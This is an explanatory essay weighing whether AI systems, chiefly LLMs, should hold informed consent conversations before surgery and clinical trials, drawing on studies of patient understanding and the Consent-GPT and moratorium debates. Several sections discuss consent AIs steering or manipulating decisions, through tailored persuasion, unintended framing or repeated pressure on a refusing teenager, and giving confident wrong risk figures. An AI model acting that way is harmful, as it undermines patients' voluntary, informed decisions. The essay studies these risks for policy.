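# Should AI Systems Conduct Informed Consent Conversations in Medicine and Research?

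## What a consent conversation is for and who holds it today

Informed consent is a capable person's voluntary agreement to a treatment or study, given after adequate disclosure and with understanding. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol someone in a clinical trial. In both settings, people usually give it at the end of a conversation in which a staff member explains what the team proposes, takes questions and asks for a decision.

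*Should ChatGPT be used to take consent from patients prior to surgery?* (Allen, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. A patient has been waiting some time for knee surgery. On the morning of the operation, someone from the surgical team hurries through an explanation of the procedure and asks the patient to sign the consent form. The paper then describes a hypothetical alternative in which the surgeon sends the patient a link to an app ahead of time. The patient can ask a virtual surgeon as many questions as they like, and the answers take account of their medical situation. At the end, the app asks whether the patient is still happy to go ahead, and the surgeon receives a transcript for the medical record.

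Some researchers would let AI hold part or all of the consent conversation, others would forbid it, and a third group would allow it only beside a human. The dispute is about consent systems, which are conversational AIs that explain a procedure or study to a prospective patient or participant and answer questions, whether or not they also record the decision. The groups disagree partly about facts, such as whether patients understand more afterwards, and partly about what the conversation is supposed to achieve.

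### Five parts and four acts

Bioethicists commonly split valid consent into five parts. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) starts from this split. Capacity is the person's ability to make the decision, which depends on being able to take in what the team tells her. Disclosure is the team's duty to tell her what it proposes and why, along with the risks, possible benefits and alternatives. Understanding means she grasps this information and how it applies to her own situation. Voluntariness means she decides free of coercion and undue influence (roughly, threats and improper inducements or pressure). Authorisation, which Tam and colleagues call the decision, is her yes or no.

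A consent conversation consists of four acts, which people tend to treat as one when they speak of "taking consent". Someone explains the procedure, someone answers questions, someone checks whether the patient has understood, and someone accepts the decision. Accepting the decision means treating the patient's yes as valid, so that the team may act on it. The person responsible may decline to do so if the patient is plainly confused or her husband is answering for her.

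One person can do all four tasks in ten minutes, but they can also be done separately. The imagined knee app explains the operation and answers questions, then asks whether the patient is willing to go ahead. A patient who has misunderstood the operation can sincerely say yes. It is also unclear whether the app accepts the consent by recording the yes or the surgeon accepts it by filing the transcript.

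Checking the patient's understanding most needs to be kept separate from the rest of the consent conversation, because clinicians seem to be bad at judging understanding without testing it. Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, questioned patients at the anaesthesia clinic of Leipzig University Hospital after an ordinary consent conversation. Patients had to state in their own words which anaesthetic they would get, at least one of the risks they had heard about, and the alternatives discussed. Of the 366 patients in the comparison, 197 got at least one of the three wrong. The anaesthetists believed the patient had understood in 94.4% of these cases and in 95.3% of the cases where the patient got everything right, so their impressions were almost no help in identifying who had understood.

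The study took place at one hospital, and 135 of the 501 patients dropped out of the comparison. The median talk lasted 16 minutes, so the talks were not especially rushed, and patients who failed a question had spent about as long with the anaesthetist as those who passed.

The result shows why it matters how a study measures understanding. Tested understanding is how well a patient answers questions with right and wrong answers, while rated understanding is the patient's or a clinician's judgment of how well the patient understands. Patients' ratings are also unreliable. In the cancer centre survey in *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?*, most patients felt well informed, yet a substantial share could not properly state their diagnosis or the aim of their treatment, and some wrote only the word "cancer".

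### How research differs from treatment

A surgeon proposes a knee operation because she thinks it will help this patient. Researchers design a trial to answer a scientific question, and although participants may well benefit, that is not the trial's purpose. In a randomised trial, for example, chance decides which treatment a participant gets.

Many participants assume that treatment in a trial will follow their own clinical needs, even after receiving detailed information to the contrary. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes this tendency, known as the therapeutic misconception. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes a different error, therapeutic misestimation, in which the participant greatly overrates the chance of benefit or underrates the chance of harm. How much a misestimate matters depends on the person. Badly underrating the risk of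 nerve damage in the fingertips is a more serious mistake for a professional violinist than for most people. Unlike surgeons, researchers seeking consent have to correct the assumption that treatment will follow the patient's needs, which is reasonable everywhere else in the hospital.

In US research, an institutional review board (IRB), known elsewhere as a research ethics committee, must approve a study and its consent process. The governing regulation, the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), protects participants in federally supported research. In its guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes consent as a process of disclosing information, facilitating understanding and promoting a voluntary decision. HHS says the guidance still reflects its general thinking, although it predates the rule's 2018 revision. A signed form alone is not an adequate process, and people should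 have the chance to get their own questions addressed. The IRB normally has to approve any change to the process or its documents before researchers use it.

However, a committee reviews the written form but usually not what staff then say aloud. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, describe current forms as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade reading level, roughly that of a 16-year-old. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, call oversight of spoken information inconsistent. They reviewed 148 studies and found that only three instruments for assessing consent had high-quality evidence of validity and reliability, and the questionnaire researchers use most was not one of them.

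### Who holds the conversation

Surgeons often delegate the consent conversation. *Consent-GPT*, a journal article by Allen and her co-authors, describes this as common practice in Britain's National Health Service. The task mostly goes to junior doctors, who have their medical degrees but are still training under a senior clinician. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says that before delegating, senior doctors should consider how complex the information is, how uncertain the outcome is, whether the patient already trusts one of the two doctors, and whether anything about the patient's condition is unusual. Delegation also has legal limits.

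Many junior doctors do not feel ready to hold consent conversations. In the hospital survey in *Valid consent in the acute hospital setting*, just under a third of junior doctors thought they had received adequate information and training for these discussions. Only 12 said they had had enough opportunity to watch senior colleagues hold them, and 37% were confident that their practice met current legal requirements. *Perspectives on Current Attitudes, Enablers, and Barriers to Obtaining Surgical Informed Consent* (Teoh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported a more positive result among 380 doctors in training in Western Australia. Of these, 57.4% strongly felt comfortable and confident obtaining surgical consent, though fewer than a quarter of those invited replied. Confidence is also weak evidence of a good conversation, given how confident the Leipzig anaesthetists were.

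The conditions of consent conversations vary widely. *Patient satisfaction with surgical informed consent at Jimma Medical Center, Ethiopia* reports that a general practitioner or resident obtained consent from 81% of 372 patients. For 56%, the conversation took place immediately before surgery, and 12 patients had it on the operating table. It took less than five minutes in 62% of cases.

Even disclosure, the most basic part of a consent conversation, is often incomplete. *Anesthesiologist to Patient Communication*, a systematic review, includes a study of 91 consultations with parents whose children were about to have an anaesthetic. In 27 of them, nobody discussed any risk. In another 23, parents heard only a general statement that risk existed. Serious risks came up in four of the 91.

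Research teams tend to split the consent conversation between staff. The cancer researchers interviewed for *Physician-Investigator, Research Coordinator, and Patient Perspectives on Dual-Role Consent in Oncology* mostly had the physician introduce the trial and its clinical rationale, then hand over to a research coordinator. All the coordinators and all but one of the physicians preferred it that way. Of the 115 research staff surveyed about these discussions in *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 46% were research nurses or midwives, 27% were study coordinators and 19% were principal investigators.

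Nurses who take over a consent conversation from a doctor may lack information they need. Those interviewed for *Challenges regarding informed consent in recruitment to clinical research* had to complete the whole consent process after a doctor's introduction that most of them had not heard. Some could not answer follow-up questions, such as how the study drug interacts with other medicines. *Patient-Centered Activities Performed by Clinical Research Nurses in Clinical Trials*, a review, reports that these nurses explain the study and support the patient's decision but often are not responsible for obtaining the signature.

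So teams already divide the four acts among several people. A consent system would tend to replace a research nurse or a doctor two years out of medical school, and rarely the surgeon or lead investigator.

### How much people understand afterwards

The best pooled figures for trial participants still come from Tam and colleagues, who combined 103 studies published up to October 2013, covering 135 groups of participants. They excluded studies that tested improved ways of informing people, so the figures describe ordinary consent.

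| What participants understood or could do | Pooled share | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They may withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Participation is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
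| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Other treatment is available after withdrawal | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| The trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| No therapeutic misconception | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Placebo and randomisation come last, and patients are unlikely to have met either idea in ordinary care. Two thirds of participants counted as understanding the risks, but only 55% could name one. Open questions, which people answer in their own words, gave lower scores on several elements than closed questions did. Tam and colleagues think closed questions may overstate understanding, so some of the true figures are probably lower than those in the table.

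Some studies tested people straight after the consent talk and others years later, so part of the shortfall may be forgetting. Understanding also varies widely around the averages. *The reality of informed consent*, a later systematic review, lists one study in which 96% of participants knew that taking part was voluntary and another in which 53.6% did. In a third, the share was 85% among urban participants and 21% among rural ones.

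No element improved over the 30 years of data. Tam and colleagues suggest that understanding may have reached a ceiling, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a gain. A 2024 paper in *PLOS One* was presented as an update of this work, but its figures are unusable because the journal's editors retracted it, citing concerns about possible manipulation of the publication process (*Retraction*, 2025).

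There is less evidence for surgery. *Informed consent* (2009), a systematic review of literature up to 2006, found adequate overall understanding in 6 of 21 surgical studies and adequate understanding of risks in 5 of 14. These figures count studies and don't show what share of patients understood. *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery* tested 414 patients and found complete recall of the diagnosis in 94.2%, the operation in 81.6% and the complications in 55.6%. *Patient knowledge of surgical informed consent and shared decision-making process* pooled seven Ethiopian studies and estimated that 32% of surgical patients had knowledge of informed consent, with single studies ranging from 10.5% to 46.9%.

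Patients know what is wrong with them and roughly what the surgeon will do, but they know much less about the risks, which they would need to understand in order to refuse.

### Three ways to build a consent system

Suppose the knee patient types: "My mother had a blood clot after her knee operation. Will I get one?"

A rule-based chatbot shows only answers that people wrote and approved beforehand. It matches the question to a stored topic, by keywords or a menu, and displays the text filed there. The patient would get the standard paragraph on blood clots, with the general risk and warning signs, but nothing about her mother unless somebody had foreseen that question.

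A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues, then trained further to give useful replies. It writes each answer anew, a fragment at a time, so nobody can approve the exact words in advance. It would probably respond to the point about the mother by explaining that clots in a close relative can raise a person's own risk, and suggest telling the surgeon. It might add a percentage, which could be correct or could be the figure for a different operation.

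Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the LLM answers. The hospital supplies approved documents, and the software divides them into passages. When a patient asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model, with an instruction to base the answer on them. The patient would then get the hospital's own figure for this operation, in sentences written for her. If the leaflet does not cover family history, a well-built system will tell her so and refer her to the surgical team, though the model can still answer from its training instead.

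LLMs can do more in consent than answer questions. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) maps seven uses, including plain-language rewriting, translation and teach-back, in which patients repeat the information in their own words to reveal misunderstandings. It also lists failures, including hallucination (fluent but false statements), omission and demographic bias. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) covers 27 studies of digital consent to treatment, eight of them involving AI, and concludes that AI was not yet suitable for use without medical oversight. Its search ended in June 2024, so the models in those studies are several generations old.

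The choice of design determines how much an ethics committee can approve in advance. The committee can read a rule-based chatbot's answers line by line, as it would a form. With RAG, it can approve the documents but not the sentences the model writes from them. With an LLM alone, it has no fixed text to approve. The same is true of a human coordinator, except that an LLM's conversations leave a transcript.

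## The case for letting AI hold the conversation

The fullest case for handing the consent conversation to AI is *Consent-GPT*, by Jemima Allen, Brian Earp, Julian Koplin and Dominic Wilkinson, who work mainly at Oxford and at Monash University in Melbourne. The paper starts from the fact that surgeons already delegate the conversation to junior doctors, many of whom lack the time and knowledge to do it well. It argues that a consent system should therefore be compared with the junior doctor the patient would otherwise have met, not with an ideal surgeon who has an hour to spare.

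The article supports this with two surveys. Of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 73.3% had always taken consent unsupervised, and 57% said that no senior colleague had ever formally explained the procedure to them. Fully trained surgeons also differ widely on which risks they think they have to mention.

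The proposal covers only the second of the two usual stages of consent to surgery, which is less than its name suggests. In the first stage, the surgeon and the patient discuss the options and what matters to the patient, who decides in principle to go ahead. Later, someone goes through the details of the operation and gets the form signed. Surgeons mostly delegate only this second stage. The article's example is Jane, a mother of three who has already discussed contraception with her doctor and wants a tubal ligation, an operation that permanently closes the fallopian tubes. Her app works like the one described for the knee patient. Her doctor deals with anything the app could not resolve and, on the day of the operation, briefly confirms the information and her consent.

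The paper simulates this conversation with an LLM. When Jane writes that the operation sounds invasive but that she doesn't want to upset her partner, the model replies that the decision is primarily about her, mentions less permanent kinds of contraception and suggests talking to her doctor or a counsellor. A junior doctor with ten minutes could easily do worse. However, the model's opening explanation lists infection, bleeding and several other risks but leaves out pain, and it states without qualification that the operation won't affect her periods. The model mentions pain and limits the claim about periods to "the majority of women" only after Jane complains. A real patient might never have complained, and so might not have received these corrections, though newer models would probably do better than this one from 2023.

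The article answers most objections by comparing LLMs with current practice. It points out that junior doctors also make mistakes, and that hospitals already keep electronic records containing information as sensitive as the transcripts would. Critics have disputed its similar argument about patients' trust. The article does accept that responsibility is different. Under General Medical Council guidance, a delegate should notice when a question is beyond her and refer it to a senior colleague, but an LLM could not assess its own abilities or bear responsibility in the way a person can. The article therefore proposes that the treating doctor remain responsible and that developers share liability for faults.

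The authors say they have not explicitly argued for adopting the system, but they think that wherever it is acceptable to delegate consent to a junior doctor, an LLM would probably do the job better. If evidence confirms this, they add, health professionals may have an ethical obligation to use the AI instead.

### Five models for research

*Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to clinical trials. Research consent usually combines an information sheet with a conversation, and the paper's five models differ in which of these the LLM takes over.

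In the most modest version, participants still get the sheet and the conversation, and the LLM is an extra source they can consult. This needs little change to the rules, but it saves researchers no work and gives participants another thing to read.

An LLM could instead replace the information sheet. Participants would get explanations suited to their questions and could keep access to the transcript as their take-home copy. The IRB would approve a base script and a minimum set of facts, which the LLM would adapt. Most jurisdictions would have to change their rules to allow this. If an IRB insisted on exact wording, the LLM would lose its advantage, and a rule-based chatbot would be easier to build.

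Replacing only the conversation with AI raises fewer problems with wording than replacing the sheet, because IRBs don't approve what researchers say aloud. It would also produce a transcript of a conversation that usually goes unrecorded. But a text-based system can't see a participant hesitate or look confused. Replacing both the sheet and the conversation would combine the problems of each, and the authors think it unlikely to be acceptable in the medium term.

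They recommend a hybrid in which participants choose the traditional process, the LLM, or both. Allen and colleagues rate the models as follows.

| Use of the LLM | Accuracy and usefulness | Autonomy | Personalisation | Accountability | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplement | High | Moderate | Low | High | High |
| Replaces the sheet | Moderate | High | High | Moderate | Low |
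| Replaces the conversation | High | High | High | Low | Moderate |
| Replaces both | Moderate | Moderate | High | Low | Low |
| Hybrid | High | High | High | High | Moderate |

The paper's ratings are judgments, not measurements, and some are hard to follow. It is unclear why the supplement rates low on personalisation when participants could ask the same LLM the same questions. Staff time is not a separate criterion, which makes the hybrid look better, since the paper says it requires the most work from researchers and IRBs of the five options.

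### The hybrid, step by step

The paper illustrates the hybrid with an imagined patient called Ari, whose doctor has told her that she is eligible for a trial. The process would run like this:

1. A researcher meets the prospective participant in person and makes a first, fairly superficial check that she is suitable and willing.
2. She chooses the traditional route, the LLM or both. Ari chooses the LLM.
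3. The researcher sends her a link, and she discusses the study with the LLM in as much depth as she wants. Ari does this at home, shows the app to her partner and thinks it over for a few days.
4. If she wants to take part, she signs on the same platform.
5. The LLM writes her a personalised information sheet, which includes required information that did not come up in the conversation.
6. The LLM also writes an interaction report for the researcher. It gives the length of the conversation, the number and type of questions, her main concerns and any signs of confusion or hesitation.
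7. She can ask for a follow-up conversation in which a researcher checks her understanding and willingness.
8. She keeps access to the LLM during the trial, for questions and check-ins, and can use it afterwards to ask how researchers are using her data.

The IRB would approve the base script and training data beforehand and audit a random sample of transcripts and reports.

The personalised sheet comes after the signature, so a participant could agree to the trial and only then read about a risk she had not thought to ask about. One fix, suggested elsewhere in the paper, is to embed the LLM in a platform that presents all the required information at least once. The sheet would then summarise information the participant had already been given.

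The follow-up conversation is also optional. People who know they are confused may well ask for it, but people who don't realise they have misunderstood something have no reason to. This second group could include anyone with the therapeutic misconception.

When Allen and colleagues published their paper, nobody had yet built and tested an LLM for research consent. They point out that a well-known earlier system, which others had described as an LLM, was a rule-based chatbot. Some critics would ban LLMs from research consent because of their power to persuade. Allen and colleagues propose that an LLM should be exactly as persuasive as a human researcher, though they admit that this would be difficult to measure.

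### Why relying on software need not weaken autonomy

Wilkinson and Levy (2024) argue in *Scaffolding informed consent* that people's judgment depends heavily on others. If they are right, the worry that a consent system comes between patients and their own judgment assumes that patients judge far more independently than they do. Their paper is mainly about doctors, families and friends, and mentions LLMs only briefly.

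Wilkinson and Levy begin with ordinary knowledge. In a couple, one partner may remember the birthdays and the other the bills. Most people think they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. Wilkinson and Levy favour the explanation that people count knowledge as their own when they can rely on others to have it.

Wilkinson and Levy then argue that values work in a similar way. A woman may sincerely value self-determination without being able to say what it requires when it conflicts with something else she cares about. She works that out by talking to people she trusts and watching what they do. If a hospital asks her to decide without those people, she becomes less able to act on her own values. Wilkinson and Levy call these supports scaffolds and conclude that respecting autonomy includes a duty to provide them. They also claim that other people's contributions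 are part of the patient's thinking and not just material for it, but a reader can reject that and still accept the practical advice.

In one example, a recently divorced 43-year-old woman has breast cancer. Her doctor explains the options, then asks whether there is someone she has found it helpful to talk to about big decisions. The doctor also asks what kind of help she wants, such as only the facts or a recommendation, and she remains free to decide alone.

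One objection is that some choices, such as ending a pregnancy, requesting assisted dying or donating a kidney, should be entirely the patient's own. Wilkinson and Levy reply that these patients need protection only from unwanted influence. They admit that doctors will often know too little about a patient's life to tell which influences are unwanted.

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) applies the idea to LLMs. It compares a house buyer, who looks at property websites, asks relatives and hires a lawyer, with a patient, who may agree to surgery after one talk with a doctor. An LLM could answer questions that patients don't ask because they seem too trivial for a doctor's time. It could also help patients work out how a general value, such as staying independent, applies to the treatments available, and prepare them to discuss the choice with their family. In the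 process the paper describes, a doctor talks with the patient before and after the LLM conversation and obtains the final consent.

The paper acknowledges that the same help could also steer patients, for example if the order of an LLM's questions implies how much quality of life is worth giving up for a longer life. Comparing patients' choices with and without the LLM would not settle whether it had steered them, because better understanding should change some choices too. The paper suggests also checking whether choices fit the values patients stated earlier and stay stable on reflection, and whether patients can explain them in terms of their own priorities.

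They also consider "autonomy atrophy", the possibility that patients and doctors lose skills they no longer practise. They respond with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory. Writing turned out to be worth any loss of memory, and they think LLMs may be worth a similar loss. The comparison is loose because an LLM, unlike a written page, adapts to the person using it, which is why steering is a concern.

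The scaffolding argument shows that outside help does not make consent defective, but not that an LLM is the right sort of help. Wilkinson and Levy have in mind people who share the patient's values and respect her enough to listen, while a consent system comes from the hospital or research team proposing the procedure. Their argument gives more support to a system that helps a patient talk to the people she trusts, as Ari's does, than to one that replaces them.

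### Children and teenagers

The group is more cautious about children. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, imagine Emily, an 11-year-old whose curved spine has worsened despite two years in a brace. Her surgeons recommend spinal fusion, but she loves gymnastics and fears losing her flexibility. She goes quiet in appointments. Her father wants the operation and her mother wants to continue with the brace. All three use an LLM at home, the parents separately from each other. Emily asks whether she will be able to carry her school bag, and the LLM helps her write a list of questions for the surgeon.

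The paper sets out three pathways, based on the law in England and Wales. For children too young to decide, the parents give consent and the LLM helps the child take part. When under-16s are mature enough to consent for themselves (known as Gillick competence), the LLM should respect their wish to keep information from their parents. Patients of 16 or 17, whom the law presumes capable, get adult-level information and decide whether their parents are involved.

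If a young person who is capable of deciding refuses treatment, the LLM should not keep asking them to reconsider. Unlike a doctor with limited appointment time, software can keep asking until the patient gives in. The proposal also requires a clinician to review the conversations and a paediatrician to follow up, so for children the LLM is only a supplement.

### What the public thinks

The group ran two surveys on whether people would regard consent given through an AI as valid. The smaller one, reported on a research poster also called *Consent-GPT*, randomly assigned 269 people online to read about a patient whose surgeon delegates consent either to a junior doctor or to an AI. Of those who read about the AI, 80.6% judged the consent valid, compared with 95.6% of those who read about the junior doctor.

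In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with a third group, who read that the treating surgeon held the conversation. They recruited 416 people in the UK in November 2024 and excluded 40, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. The remaining 376 read about Robin, who needs an operation to remove the gallbladder. Everyone saw the same transcript, written by GPT-4, with only the speaker's label changed. But Robin had either ten minutes with the doctor on the morning of surgery or two weeks' access to the app. In both versions where the treating surgeon delegated the conversation, the surgeon checked the result before operating.

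| Response | AI | Junior doctor | Surgeon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 87.6% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Strongly agreed that it was valid | 62.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 59.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| Justified in suing over a complication Robin had heard about (median, 0–100) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Justified in suing over a complication nobody had mentioned (median, 0–100) | 81 | 71 | 75 |

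Most people accepted the AI's version as valid, but far fewer would have been happy with it, and 35.5% said they would be dissatisfied, compared with at most 7% for the junior doctor. The words were identical and the AI gave Robin much more time, so the gap probably reflects what people think of AI or of losing a face-to-face conversation. One participant wrote that the AI "probably explained it more clearly than a real doctor would". Another found consent to an AI less meaningful than consent to a person. People rated their trust in medical advice from their doctors at 8.4 out of 10, and from a specialised medical AI at 4.1.

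The validity figures give the proposal only modest support. Participants judged a process that included a surgeon's check, so they did not endorse an AI working alone. They read a transcript rather than deciding about their own bodies, although 62% had consented to surgery before. Nobody in the sample was over 60, though many surgical patients are. Earlier research cited in the paper also found that the public tends to count consent as valid if the person is capable of deciding, even when the decision is not well informed. A high score may therefore mean that people saw Robin as a competent adult who said yes.

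### Is the usual delegate a high enough standard?

*Augmenting research consent* states that an LLM does not have to be perfect, only "as good as (or better than) human processes". This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject LLMs for sometimes making mistakes, since nobody bans junior doctors for that. But it is much less convincing as a sufficient reason to replace those doctors with LLMs.

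The figures in *Consent-GPT* describe delegation that arguably breaks General Medical Council guidance, which says that a delegate must have suitable training and know enough about the procedure, its harms and the alternatives. A trainee who doesn't know the risks fails that requirement. An LLM that does better than this trainee improves on an arrangement that hospitals should not be using. It may or may not do better than a trained and supervised junior doctor, which the guidance permits.

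Supporters can reply that AI should be compared with the doctors patients actually meet. Reformers have had a long time to improve consent, but Tam and colleagues found no improvement in trial participants' understanding over 30 years of studies. Supporters might add that it would be wrong to wait for a perfect AI system if one available today is better than current practice.

 That is a good reason to add a consent system now, but it does not require taking the junior doctor away.

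An app that only matched junior doctors would also copy a bad habit. According to the article, junior doctors currently ask patients whether they understand but don't formally test their understanding, and the imagined app would do the same. The Leipzig anaesthetists could barely tell which patients had understood, so an impression of understanding is poor evidence that a patient has understood. Junior doctors are short of time, but software could easily ask every patient a few questions with right and wrong answers, so it makes sense to hold it to a higher standard.

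Even at the same error rate, an AI system could also do more harm than doctors. A junior doctor who forgets to mention a risk of an operation misinforms her own patients, while a consent system with the same gap could misinform everyone who has that operation at every hospital using it. The system's gap is easier to correct once someone finds it.

There is still little evidence on how AI compares with doctors in consent conversations. In 2023, *Consent-GPT* identified a need to compare patients' understanding after talking to junior doctors and to LLMs. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a later systematic review, found only five papers on using AI to obtain consent, 15.2% of those it included.

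### Does human review cancel the time saved?

The best-known efficiency figure is that consent took 11 days less with a chatbot called Gia than with staff. *Consent-GPT* cites it in support of LLMs, and *Is Consent-GPT valid?* calls Gia "LLM-supported", but Gia is rule-based, as *Augmenting research consent* had already noted. The figure is also a poor measure of how many hours staff worked, because it covers the time from referral to completed consent, and people may finish sooner simply because they don't have to wait for an appointment.

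The staff time saved depends on how much a human has to check. In a survey of 550 UK surgeons cited in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, 49% completed consent discussions in ten minutes or less. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a surgeon can read 2,400 words in ten minutes. A patient who uses an app for two weeks could easily produce a longer transcript, which would take more time to read than the conversation it replaced. The work would also move from the junior doctor to the surgeon, whose time is scarcer.

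*Consent-GPT* leaves open whether reviewing the LLM's conversations would take surgeons longer than the present system, and Allen and colleagues accept that checking every conversation could cancel much of the gain. They suggest that researchers read a random sample of transcripts, or that the LLM flag the conversations that need attention. Sampling saves time but leaves most patients' conversations unread. Flagging depends on the LLM detecting that something went wrong, and a model that has given a patient the wrong figure without any sign of doubt is unlikely to flag it.

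## The case for forbidding it in research

In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (2023), Jennifer Bard, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, treats the persuasive power of LLMs as a reason to keep them out of research consent altogether, whereas Allen and her co-authors see a risk that researchers can manage. The piece is a short version of a longer law review article. Bard is concerned with research rather than ordinary treatment, and most of all with commercial drug trials.

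### Why the argument starts from Tuskegee

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the disease untreated. Staff let the men believe they were receiving care and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. Public anger at the study led to the federal research rules that became the Common Rule. In 1997 President Clinton apologised to the survivors and promised to rebuild trust. Bard regards the rules as a promise the country made to the people it had harmed, and she thinks banning persuasive AI is the only reasonable way to keep that promise.

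Tuskegee supports the case for checking research before it starts. It is not evidence about subtle persuasion, because the staff deceived the men with plain lies and silence and had no need to tailor a message to anyone. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, a 2025 law article, describes the rules that followed Tuskegee as a shift from holding doctors liable after an injury to preventing the injury. If prevention is the lesson, a consent method that no committee can check in advance defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

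### The argument step by step

Bard's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. US research rules forbid undue influence on the decision to take part, and participants cannot waive this protection. It goes further than the law on consent to treatment because researchers run a study to obtain information, not to serve the participant's interests.
2. AI can adapt its words, voice and appearance to whatever persuades a particular person. An avatar could appear as a prominent scientist to one person and a film star to another, or copy the participant's own way of speaking.
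3. Ethics committees must approve recruitment and consent materials in advance, which they cannot do if the material changes with each person.
4. Sponsors stand to make a great deal of money from a successful drug, find it hard to enrol enough people, and are under pressure to recruit groups that past trials left out.
5. The US should therefore bar persuasive AI from research consent until more is known about how to control its influence.

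She wants either the executive branch to act immediately, as it has on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous), or the research community to act on its own. She also says a ban would not affect any ongoing study, which seems inconsistent with her statement that AI already plays a role in recruiting participants.

If participants cannot waive the protection against undue influence, then warning them that the assistant may try to persuade them, and having them tick a box, would not make the persuasion acceptable. But the rules forbid only undue influence, so Bard still has to show that AI's influence is undue.

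### Which systems the ban would cover

It is unclear what counts as "persuasive AI". Most of Bard's examples are systems built to influence people, such as advertising software and avatars that respond to emotional cues. She also mentions a program, announced in 2022, that trained people over a series of interactions to prefer an option its makers had already chosen. A ban on such systems in research consent would be easy to defend, but it would not cover most proposed consent systems, because an LLM instructed to explain a study and answer questions is a different sort of product.

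Her point about advance review applies more broadly, to any LLM, with or without RAG, whatever its developers intend. An LLM might also steer people without anyone wanting it to, because its tone and framing are hard to predict and control, according to SciBiome's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?*, which introduces a 2026 case study of a first-in-human cancer trial. On this broad reading, the ban covers every consent system with an LLM and spares only rule-based chatbots.

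The broad reading fits Bard's reasoning better, since few sponsors would describe their own system as persuasive. But it needs evidence that she does not give. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) leaves little doubt that AI can persuade people. Bard still needs to show that a system shifts their decisions even when nobody has told it to.

It is also uncertain how much of AI's persuasive power comes from adapting to the individual, which is the part that worries her most. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicting results from earlier studies. One found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Another found that personalisation had only small effects and that the amount of factual content was a main source of persuasion. If facts do most of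 the persuading, a ban on film-star avatars would miss the main danger. The problem would also be harder to identify, because a consent conversation is supposed to supply facts, and the fault would lie in which ones the system chose.

### Would the same argument forbid human recruiters?

Ethics committees don't review what human recruiters say either, and good recruiters also adapt, dropping jargon or slowing down when someone looks worried. If consent were valid only if someone had approved the exact words, nearly all research consent would be invalid, which Bard clearly does not believe.

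Human recruiters sometimes choose their words to encourage enrolment. *Participants' perspectives of being recruited into a randomised trial* describes a trial of a weight-loss diet before bowel cancer surgery. Researchers who coached the recruiters advised them not to compare randomisation to the toss of a coin or say that "the computer chooses", because an earlier study had shown that such phrases can hinder recruitment. They also told recruiters to balance the diet's possible benefits against the real uncertainty about whether it works, so the coaching was not seriously improper. Still, Bard would presumably object if a company had tuned an LLM's wording for the same reason.

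Bard says that humans conducting consent conversations would never be allowed to do what her avatars could do. This is surely true of impersonating a film star, but it is less clear for an avatar that merely resembles the participant, since research teams sometimes send recruiters who share a community's language or background.

A better reply for her is that human recruiters have limits. A recruiter has one face and one voice, and people have a lifetime of practice at noticing when another person is selling them something. A biased recruiter also reaches fewer people than a biased consent system. But these differences support restricting AI at least as well as they support banning it. For example, a regulator could forbid impersonation and emotion-reading and still allow a plain text assistant.

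A ban would also have drawbacks, because conversations with humans bring their own pressures. *RESPECT*, a paper about a consent system of that name, raises the possibility that conversational AI could help people whose decisions are affected by deference to authority or a wish to look like a "model" participant, but it does not show that this happens. Keeping the existing process is also risky, given the gaps that Tam and colleagues found in participants' understanding.

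### What a transcript can show

Allen and colleagues reply to Bard's proposal by arguing that an LLM's transcripts could make consent easier to oversee. They add that researchers could program how persuasive an LLM is and monitor its persuasiveness afterwards, which "is not really possible with human consent conversations".

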